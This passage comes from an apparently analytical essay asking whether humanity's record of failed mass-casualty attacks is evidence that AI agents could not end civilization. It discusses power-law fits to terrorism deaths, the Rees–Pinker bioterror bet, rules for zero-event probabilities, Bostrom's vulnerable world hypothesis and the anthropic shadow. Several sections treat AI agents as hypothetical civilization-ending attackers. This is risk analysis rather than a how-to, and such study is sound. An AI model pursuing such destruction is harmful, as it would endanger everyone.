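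They also forecast that from 2012 to 2021 there would be a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack as large as the one on New York, if deadly attacks continued at their 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year. None occurred. That was the more likely outcome even under their highest estimate, so we can't use it to tell which of the curves was best.

### From 3,000 deaths to 8 million

The same curve can be pushed far beyond the largest attack on record. Suppose an attack kills at least 3,000 people. The chance that it kills at least 8 million, which is about a thousandth of humanity, is

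(8,000,000 ÷ 3,000)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000016

or 1.6 in 100,000. At the 2007 rate of attacks, the fitted power law implies an attack with at least 3,000 deaths roughly every twenty years. One with at least 8 million would then come about once in 1.25 million years. Vasco Grilo's "astronomically low" probabilities of extinction come from the same general method.

Small changes to the exponent make a large difference this far into the tail. In about 15 percent of Clauset and Woodard's samples, the tail started at a lower death toll and was heavier, with an average exponent of −1.21 for the chance of exceeding a given size. The tail was heavier still for attacks where the attackers and victims came from different countries, with an exponent of about −0.93. The table applies each exponent to an attack that has already killed 3,000 people.

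| Exponent | Chance of at least 8 million deaths | Chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (all attacks) | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| −1.21 (the heavier fits) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| −0.93 (international attacks) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 950,000 |

The last column shows that two exponents, both estimated from real attacks, can produce extinction estimates that differ about a thousandfold. Its figures should not be taken literally.

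Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written two books on the decline of violence and other human misfortunes, rejects this sort of calculation. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that the scattered data points in the tail of a distribution generally stray from any smooth curve, which makes estimation impossible. He concludes that we know only that very bad things can happen.

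Pinker's view is too pessimistic for attacks within the range that has actually occurred, but it seems to me right for larger ones. Clauset and Woodard checked the fit of the power law and found that its departures from the data were no larger than chance would produce. However, they could not statistically distinguish the power law from the other two curves. All three give similar estimates at 2,749 deaths but very different ones at 8 million. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, records that other statisticians questioned the method's assumptions that terrorist attacks are independent of one another and come from a single unchanging distribution.

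But if, as Pinker objects, we cannot estimate the chance of an attack that kills 8 million people, we cannot call that chance negligible either.

The extrapolation may be too high. Bombs, guns and fires account for most large attacks, and each has a physical limit. No truck bomb could kill 8 million people, whatever curve fits past truck bombings. Clauset and Woodard also warn that the rate of large attacks might fall faster than the rate of small ones, for example if governments get better at stopping ambitious plots, and that their method would then overestimate the danger.

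It could just as easily be too low, because nobody knows why attack sizes follow a power law. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two proposed explanations. In Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's explanation, terrorists try to carry out plans that states try to stop. In a simple version, a plot's potential death toll grows with planning time *t* as e^(*at*), while the share of plots not yet stopped falls as e^(−*bt*). A plot's potential death toll reaches *x* at time ln(*x*)/*a*, so the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is *x*^(−*b*/*a*). To match the data, *b*/*a* has to be about 1.4.

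In this model, the exponent depends on how fast attackers make progress and how fast the authorities find them. An attacker whose plans grew deadlier twice as fast, but who faced the same monthly risk of detection, would have an exponent of −0.7. The chance of going from 3,000 deaths to 8 million would then be about 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 63,000. The model may well be wrong, but it shows why an exponent measured on human terrorists might not apply to attackers with different abilities.

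Weapons that spread by themselves are a more direct problem. Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease passes from one victim to the next, so the number of deaths need not depend on how many attackers there were or how much they released. Clauset and Woodard note that death tolls from unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than those from guns, knives and explosives, but such attacks have been too rare to affect the overall curve much. No terrorist attack in their data started an epidemic that killed millions, so the data contain almost no information about how likely such an attack is.

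Forecasters don't seem to treat such disasters as very large terrorist attacks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarizes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 0.8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 3 percent among specialists in biological risk. Extending the terrorism curve to the same number of deaths gives about one in ten million. The comparison is loose, because the forecasts are only opinions and also cover laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes. But even the lower forecast is some 80,000 times the figure from the curve, and differences in coverage are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

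### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees has been warning about this sort of disaster since the early 2000s. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that one act of bioterror or one "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. He said he fervently hoped to lose. Pinker took the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity.

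Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he doubted that any government could enforce rules on all of them. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with Pinker, Rees (2021) adds that decades of gradual progress don't settle the concern, because one extreme event can outweigh them. Biotechnology, unlike a nuclear weapon, needs no conspicuous special-purpose equipment. Rees's nightmare was a lone expert who thought there were too many people in the world and didn't care who died.

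Pinker replied that prophets of doom have a poor record and get credit for sounding serious. He also argued that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. His best argument was a multiplication like the one in the first section. Few people are eager for senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Real plots also tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance, as Aum's did. Rees answered that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

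Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus had come from. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed that they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they put off settling. By June 2021 the leak theory had gained support, although most experts still favoured an animal origin. Pinker and Rees wrote then that the bet might never be settled, and neither appears to have announced a result since.

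UnHerd thought that a laboratory origin would be a blow to Pinker. He would certainly lose the bet, but he would lose it because of an accident. His multiplication covers only people who want to kill, so it could be sound and still not apply to careless researchers. Kelly's ceiling is also limited to what one person can do on purpose. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, a few people caused millions of deaths without having a cause or recruiting anyone to it.

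## How much can a record of zero catastrophes prove?

No careless researcher or deliberate killer has ever ended civilization, even if Covid-19 came from a lab. Doctors often have to interpret a count of zero, for example when a surgeon has never lost a patient to a new operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole surgery. They warned that a complication can still happen after a series of patients without one, and recommended a simple formula for how likely it might be.

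### Two rules for an event that has never happened

The formula is the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/*n*. To derive this, suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of producing the event and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through all *n* without the event is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

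(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the approximation for more than 30 trials. With 30 or fewer trials, the exact formula is safer.

The upper bound on a risk can be far higher than the risk is likely to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject before a scan, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times that of the old dye, but nobody would conclude that the risk is probably that high.

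The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of the chance that the event happens on the next trial. It keeps the assumptions of a constant *p* and independent trials, and also assumes that before the first trial we consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* trials without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 such trials is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *n* trials without the event are followed by another, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the event happens on the next trial is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

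Laplace's extra assumption is strong because it makes the event as likely as not on the first trial. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that anyone using the rule when two countries first had nuclear weapons would have put the chance of nuclear war in the next year at 50 percent. It suggests choosing a more sensible starting probability and adding a number *M* to the denominator to match, which gives 1/(*n* + *M* + 2).

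Under this correction, the human record barely lowers an estimate that was already low. Suppose somebody in 1945 put the chance of civilization ending at 1 in 1,000 a year. After 81 years without a catastrophe, the corrected rule lowers that only to 1 in 1,081. Nearly all of this person's confidence still comes from whatever justified the first figure. Winkler and colleagues found that estimates from zero events are unusually sensitive to the starting assumption. With no events in 20 trials, assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral gave upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 13 percent.

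### What counts as a trial?

Both rules need a value for *n*, and the history of people failing to end civilization offers several.

| Trial | Number without a success | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1945 | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| A serious attempt | 20 | 14% (exact formula) | 4.5% |
| A person | 8 billion | 3.75 in 10 billion | 1.25 in 10 billion |

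Twenty attempts is a generous count. If we include only Aum and RISE, the exact upper bound is 78 percent.

The rows differ so much because they concern different things. A rate per year describes the danger in the world as it has been, so it suits the broad presumption Katja Grace mentions, that nothing has ever rapidly destroyed the world. It is a poor guide to the danger from any particular attacker, because it gives a year when nobody tried the same weight as 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway. The starting date is also debatable, though beginning in 1945 at least leaves out the centuries when hardly anyone could have ended civilization.

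The result of Laplace's rule also depends on how we divide up the time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2 in 3. If it is ten trials of a year each, the chance is 11 in 21. Their corrected formula gives the chance of *t* more quiet years after *T* quiet years as 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), however we divide them. After 81 years without the end of civilization, the formula gives an 11 percent chance that it will end in the next ten. Few people would accept that figure, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when we already have reason to expect a long wait. The rule of three doesn't depend on how we divide the time, because 3/972 a month and 3/81 a year both come to about 3.7 percent a year.

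We should count attempts when judging the weak conclusion, that one AI agent of about human ability is unlikely to end civilization if it tries. But there have been so few attempts that counting them proves very little. It gives only an upper bound of 14 percent on the chance of success per attempt, which would be alarming as an estimate. What we know about how Aum's weapons programmes went wrong is a better reason to expect such an agent to fail.

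The strong conclusion, that no AI agent will ever succeed, requires a rate per person, which also reflects how few people have the motive and the means to end civilization. The upper bound on that rate, 3.75 in 10 billion, is small, but there could be a great many AI agents. With a billion of them, it allows up to 0.375 expected successes, or about a 31 percent chance of at least one, which is too high to be reassuring. This calculation also assumes that AI agents want to end civilization as rarely as people do, and no count of human failures can support that assumption.

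### Why "never" is so hard to establish

A clean record gives much less assurance about many future trials than about the next one. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, show that under Laplace's assumptions, the probability that *m* further trials will all be clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If 8 billion people have all been harmless, the probability that the next billion agents, all AIs, will be harmless too is 89 percent. For 8 billion AI agents it is 50 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number grows. Augustus De Morgan, a nineteenth-century admirer of Laplace, noticed the same thing. He calculated that if the first 100 cases are all alike and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases being like the first 100.

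The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a way around this in 1932. The simplest version of his method starts with a probability of one half that the event can never happen. Each trial in which it doesn't happen raises that probability, which reaches (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* such trials. Twenty failed attempts would make it 95 percent likely that no attempt could ever succeed, which is the strong conclusion or very close to it.

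But the result depends mostly on the starting probability of one half. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the method with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The method suits that question because no invention can change whether the conjecture is true, whereas an attacker's ability to end civilization depends on what people have invented.

Engineers who certify software and aircraft face the same difficulty. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, for a fixed number of past successful runs, confidence that every future run will succeed falls as the number of future runs increases. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of airliner, which may make between 100 million and a billion flights after perhaps a thousand test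 flights before certification. It proposes expanding service in stages. The tests can justify six months of service by a few aircraft, and those six months can then justify another six with a larger fleet.

We could expand the use of AI agents in the same way, and a clean record with a million of them would be a decent argument for trying two million. But an airliner stays much the same as its fleet grows, whereas developers keep replacing AI models with more capable ones. Regulators can also ground an airliner after its first crash, but we couldn't correct our AI policy after a catastrophe that ended civilization.

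### Chickens and emeralds

Both rules treat past and future trials as exchangeable. They also assume independence, which even tests of a single piece of software can lack. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who assumes that the tests are independent approaches certainty as successful tests accumulate. But if the assessor allows that the tests might be positively correlated, the confidence that the evidence can guarantee reaches a maximum and then declines towards zero. The 81 years since 1945 are surely correlated, since most weapons and institutions carried over from one year to the next.

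A more serious problem is that conditions may change. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After a perfect record of safe mornings, the chicken wrongly expected another because it did not know why the man was feeding it.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows that a record can also support incompatible predictions. He called an object *grue* if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not observed before the date is blue.

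Unlike Goodman's contrived word, the distinction between agents and human agents is ordinary. Everyone who failed to end civilization was a human agent, so their failures fit "agents cannot end civilization" and "humans cannot end civilization with the technology they have had so far" equally well. Only the first statement covers AI. To choose between them, we need to know why those people failed.

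### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) applies this worry to technology. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. We have not yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. We also cannot put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

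Inventors can reach only the balls near the top of the urn, and each one they remove exposes others. A long run of white and grey balls is therefore weaker evidence about the next draw than it would be if the urn had been well shaken. If the draws were random, Laplace's rule would put the chance of a black ball at 1 in 1,002 after a thousand white and grey ones. But in 1800 nobody could have drawn the atomic bomb, so thousands of years of earlier draws contained no information about how hard it would be to make. The same is true of any technology that is still out of reach today.

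Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a bomb had instead needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, any science student could eventually have worked out how to make one. Governments might have tried to close physics departments or confiscate glass, but Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would still have destroyed many cities.

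In that history, human nature is the same as in ours. Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. There would not need to be more of them than there are now, and they would not have to recruit anyone or work together, since a few hundred people could each destroy a city alone. He also imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after one release. He thinks civilization would probably last only a few years after such a weapon was discovered. So future human attackers may not be exchangeable with past ones, even before we consider how AI differs from people.

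We can't infer from the urn that a black ball exists. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or its global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade, so civilization could be devastated without ending. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some balls in the urn are protective inventions, and a good enough defence can end the danger that an earlier invention created.

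### Does surviving past inventions count for anything?

An optimist can reply that our history was more varied than the urn analogy suggests. Since the 1860s people have invented dynamite, aircraft, nuclear weapons and gene synthesis (making DNA to order). Each gave attackers a new means of attack, and civilization survived them all. Perhaps it survived because societies are good at noticing new dangers and restricting access to them, rather than by luck.

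This is a fair argument, and it changes the unit again, from years or people to dangerous technologies. But the list has only four. The exact upper bound on the chance that the next one ends civilization is 53 percent, and Laplace's estimate is 17 percent. A longer list would help only if its entries could have ended civilization. Dynamite and aircraft could not have, however badly governments had controlled them, so surviving them did not test how robust civilization is.

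The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but experts disagree about how likely one was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the risk from the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low.

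Suppose that a robust world was certain to survive the Cold War and that a fragile one had an even chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now think the world is twice as likely to be robust as fragile. That is some support for the optimist, but far from proof. The support may be weaker still, because in the worst case a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it.

People have also made miscalculations that happened to be survivable. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the error was in the second calculation and not the first.

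The Cold War wasn't much of a test against rogue agents either. As of 2019 nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Treaties helped, but they were much easier to enforce because the materials were scarce. Gene synthesis is more relevant because private customers can buy DNA, but it has been cheap for only a couple of decades, and turning DNA into a weapon still takes skill. There is good evidence that civilization can cope with dangerous technologies that stay expensive and in few hands, but hardly any evidence either way about those that are cheap and widespread.

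### Discounting the human record

We can give the human record partial weight. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) ask how much a self-driving car's safe record in winter counts as evidence that it will be safe in summer. They weight the winter record by an assessor's confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent confident because bad conditions make up 9 percent of summer driving, compared with 14 percent of winter driving.

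The car also completed 200 summer scenarios (short stretches of driving) without a failure. On that evidence alone, the assessor could be at least 84.4 percent confident that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised this to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer ones would have. A longer winter record would have added little, because the assessor's other assumptions limited how much it could contribute. This is also an easy case, since only the season changed, whereas going from people to AI agents is more like changing the car.

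The same idea gives a simple formula for AI. Let *c* be the probability that AI agents are comparable to people as a threat to civilization, or at least no worse. Then:

risk = *c* × (risk if they are comparable) + (1 − *c*) × (risk if they are not)

Suppose the human record persuades us that the total risk from AI agents is only 0.1 percent if they are comparable to rogue humans. If they are not, the record is irrelevant and we need another estimate. In the table, a pessimist puts it at 20 percent and an optimist at 1 percent. All these figures are invented.

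| Probability that AI agents are comparable | Pessimist's overall risk | Optimist's overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.19% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.11% |

The human record can matter a great deal. A pessimist who becomes 90 percent sure that AI agents are comparable to rogue humans should cut their estimate of the risk by nearly nine-tenths. But a longer record soon stops helping. Even if a million more years without a catastrophe lowered the risk in the comparable case from 0.1 percent to zero, the pessimist's estimate would fall only from 2.1 percent to 2 percent, because the remaining risk comes entirely from the possibility that AI agents are different.

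The human record cannot make that possibility less likely, because Aum and RISE would have failed in the same way whether or not AI agents resemble them. Any estimate of *c* has to be based on why those groups failed and what AI agents can do. A high value is plausible for one agent of roughly human ability that cannot copy itself and needs people's help, but it is much harder to defend for a billion agents that can share their work.

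## Would we be here to notice if someone had succeeded?

Every estimate so far has assumed that a success would appear in the record, but it might not. Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that remain visible after some filter. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns that none has had a fatal heart attack. The same is true of all centenarians, whatever they eat, so the finding is hardly any evidence that the diet is good for the heart.

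That researcher could correct the mistake by looking for people on the same diet who died young. We cannot do the same for the end of the world, because if somebody had killed all of humanity in 1970, no historian would be alive to record it. Any civilization that looks back finds that nobody has wiped it out, whether such attacks almost never succeed or succeed nearly everywhere. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no survivors. If it distorts our record badly enough, the premise that no human has ended civilization is true but worthless as evidence.

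### The model behind the worry

The term comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Their simplest model had already appeared in Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. It covers one stretch of the past, say a million years, in which a supervolcano may have erupted. *P* is the probability of an eruption in that time, and *Q* is the probability that humans survive an eruption if there is one. Given that people are still around, the probability that an eruption happened is

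*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The top line is the chance of an eruption that people survive. The bottom line adds the chance of no eruption.

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 quiet planets, that leaves 550 with people on them. Of those 550, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 9 percent. If the survivors take 9 percent as the risk, they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

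The factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a 1983 argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who later made the bet with Pinker. Some physicists had wondered whether a particle collider could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than a collider could produce for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues object that any planet with physicists on it must also have escaped destruction.

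Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that avoids this problem. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before a disaster could prevent their formation. Earth formed rather late, so they ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, an average of less than 2.5 billion years between disasters.

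### Why Thomas thinks the bias cancels out

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that survivors should expect to find a quiet past. But he argues that survival is also evidence, because a world full of deadly eruptions would probably have killed us, and that the two effects cancel exactly. He gets there through four cases, each slightly different from the one before:

1. Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. If 40 percent of the tosses land heads, he should become confident that the chance of heads is about 40 percent.
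2. Jacob's dog is watching, and each time she sees heads there is a known chance that she barks. She never does. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence is no further evidence about the coin. If she stays quiet after each head with probability *q*, her chance of staying quiet through *h* heads is *q*^*h*, whatever the coin's bias.
3. Jill lives on Mars, which is in no danger, and learns the whole history of Earth's volcanoes. An eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. A fatal eruption would also change how many people ever exist, but that gives Jill no reason to estimate the risk differently from Jacob.
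4. Jack lives on Earth. Unlike Jill, he could not have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past. But they know the same history, including the fact that Earth still has people, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

Jack can therefore take the observed frequency of eruptions at face value if the record is long enough. He could not have had evidence of a fatal eruption, but Thomas thinks this is irrelevant because what we should believe depends on the evidence we actually have.

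The factor of 5.5 is then correct, but people have misapplied it. It shows how quiet a past survivors should expect if they already know that *P* is 0.5, not what they should infer about *P* from a quiet past. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. Before looking at the record, they thought the chance of an eruption per period was equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

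| What happened | Chance if the risk is 1 in 2 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower risk |
| The survivors found exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 4 to 1 for the higher risk |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower risk |

The first row outweighs the second, and Jacob would get the same 72 to 1 from one head in 11 tosses. Someone who looks only at the second row will think the world is probably dangerous. Thomas compares this mistake to trusting a medical test while ignoring how common the disease is.

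A more general model later in the 2010 paper supports him, although its authors do not draw this conclusion. It covers *N* periods with *k* disasters, where each period has a chance *α* of a disaster and each disaster has a chance *β* of killing everyone. The chance of getting that history and surviving it is proportional to

*α*^*k* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *k*) (1 − *β*)^*k*

The risk of dying, *β*, appears only in the last factor, which does not contain *α*. If every value of *α* and *β* was equally likely to begin with, the estimate of *α* is Laplace's (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), the same as if disasters were harmless.

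### Is our own existence evidence?

To reach this result, Thomas assumes that Jack can learn something from the fact that he exists. Before looking at any evidence, Jack does not know that Earth still has people or that he is Jack rather than Jill. He has to find out that Earth still has people, as Jill does. Thomas also assumes that "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" are equally likely whatever the eruption rate, so learning which of them he is tells Jack nothing more about volcanoes.

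The most disputed assumption, which concerns the third case, is that Jill's confidence in an eruption should match its known chance even though an eruption can affect how many people exist. One reason to doubt this comes from the example of a man who knows that he exists but not which person he is, and who then learns that he is Jacob. He was more likely to turn out to be Jacob in a world of ten people than in a world of a hundred, so he should now think the smaller world more likely than he did before. If his confidence in an eruption had started at the known chance, it would now have to differ from it.

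Some philosophers correct the imbalance with the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with many people. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule about known chances and not worry about what someone so ignorant should believe. He expects this to be controversial.

Thomas's opponents could instead deny that survival is evidence at all, since nobody can observe their own non-existence. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, made much the same argument two years before Thomas and showed why this reply is hard to accept. In Crisford's example, you pick one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive and have to play again.

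Players who always switch guns have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through both rounds, while those who keep the same gun have almost a 1 in 2 chance. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had, you should be equally happy to switch or keep your gun. This is a strong reason for anyone who has to act on the estimate to count survival as evidence. Jonas Moss, a commenter who initially defended the opposite view, later withdrew his objection.

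### What defenders of the shadow can keep

A similar exchange followed Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the title of Thomas's paper and links to it. Will Howard proposed a game in which Jack is eliminated if a red ball is drawn from a jar. Jill watches the same draws, but for her they are only practice. Jack reaches the final decision only if he has never seen red, so Howard thought ordinary statistical reasoning was bound to mislead Jack. Howard then simulated the game, found the ordinary method was the best strategy for Jack too, and retracted his objection.

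The shadow can still be defended with an argument that Crisford himself had set out. It assumes that there are so many inhabited planets that some will have observers a million years into their history, however common disasters are. It also assumes that we should think of ourselves as randomly drawn from only the observers at that stage. Under these assumptions, the existence of somebody in our position is no longer evidence that disasters are rare, so nothing cancels the bias.

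The first supposition is plausible, but the second is strange, since it is unclear what the "same stage" would mean on another planet. In the discussion under Rose's post, the blogger Scott Alexander nevertheless thought that the shadow might still hold in this form and be about as weird as other puzzles of the kind. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that nobody seems to have argued for sampling observers in that way.

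The effect is small under more common ways of counting. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets and two possible levels of risk, 50 percent and 10 percent per period, which he initially treated as equally likely. Surviving one period lowered the probability of the higher risk to 36 percent under the self-indication assumption and to 39 percent under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, which is that we should reason as if we were a random member of some population of observers.

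More recent work also casts doubt on the anthropic shadow. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that the logic of selection applies to any kind of object, not just observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which is mainly about life on other planets, finds that the choice of population makes no real difference to the conclusions as long as the population is large enough for the question. If that is right, a result that depends on counting only observers at one exact stage is suspect.

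Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defended the idea of an anthropic shadow in 2022. They think it shortens the time Earth can expect to remain habitable by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. They worry about "anthropic fragility": if a disaster is long overdue and we have just been lucky, a small human action could set it off, as a pin can burst an overfilled balloon. Their main example is runaway global warming, but they also include nuclear war.

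If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence that the balloon is not about to burst. But that evidence comes from what nature has done to the balloon so far. Even if there were no shadow, it would be much weaker evidence about a new kind of human action.

Defenders can also still argue that an observed frequency of zero is almost certainly too low an estimate. Thomas agrees, but says the same is true of the frequency of heads when a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, and the rule of three already allows for it. The practical difference is modest even for vacuum collapse. Thomas's direct method gives a minimum average wait of 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

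The cancellation argument is convincing, and what remains of the anthropic shadow depends on an odd choice about which observers to count. But the dispute is recent, and experts in this field disagree about much simpler puzzles. For rogue humans, we can answer most of the question without settling the dispute.

### The missing middle

The anthropic shadow can hide only events that leave nobody to observe them. Ćirković and colleagues agree, and say that less severe events stay visible. Their formula shows how quickly the effect disappears. In the table, *P* is always 50 percent.

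| Chance that anyone survives the event (*Q*) | Probability that survivors infer | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | none |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 50 times |

The underestimate is somewhat larger for rarer events, but it cannot exceed 1/*Q*. An attack that killed a million people would leave plenty of survivors, so it belongs in the first row. It would remove only about one person in 8,000, so the smaller population would make little difference even if, as some people think, we are less likely to find ourselves in a world with fewer people. An attack that wrecked civilization but left scattered survivors would also be visible, because they would live among the ruins and presumably have stories about what happened.

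Historians know about wars, famines and epidemics that killed millions, but nobody has shown that a person or group acting against the institutions around them deliberately killed a million people, let alone brought down civilization. Covid-19 is not an exception, because even the lab-leak theory describes an accident. The deadliest terrorist attack in the databases killed 2,749 people, and killing all eight billion of us would take nearly three million times as many deaths. We would not be here to notice an attack that killed everyone, but that can explain only why we see no attacks at the very top of this range, not why we see none in the rest of it.

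Somebody who tries to kill everyone is much more likely to kill some people than to succeed completely. If omnicidal attacks had often succeeded on planets like ours, the surviving planets should have seen many partial successes. Curves fitted to terrorist attacks give a rough idea of how many. With the usual exponent of −1.4, they imply nearly 300,000 attacks with at least a million deaths for every one that kills eight billion. Even the curve with the heaviest tail, fitted to international attacks, implies about 4,000. These numbers are extrapolated too far beyond the data to be trusted, but the true ratio would have to be tiny for the absence of such attacks from our history to be unsurprising.

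The argument fails for a weapon that either does nothing or kills everyone. Vacuum collapse, if possible, would be like that, but no terrorist could cause it. An engineered disease is the most realistic weapon for a small group, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think that natural barriers and our ability to respond make it very hard for any disease to kill everyone. A disease that fell short could still kill millions, which we would notice. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss self-replicating nanomachines and artificial superintelligence, either of which might have fewer possible outcomes between doing nothing and killing everyone, but neither existed when past attackers made their plans.

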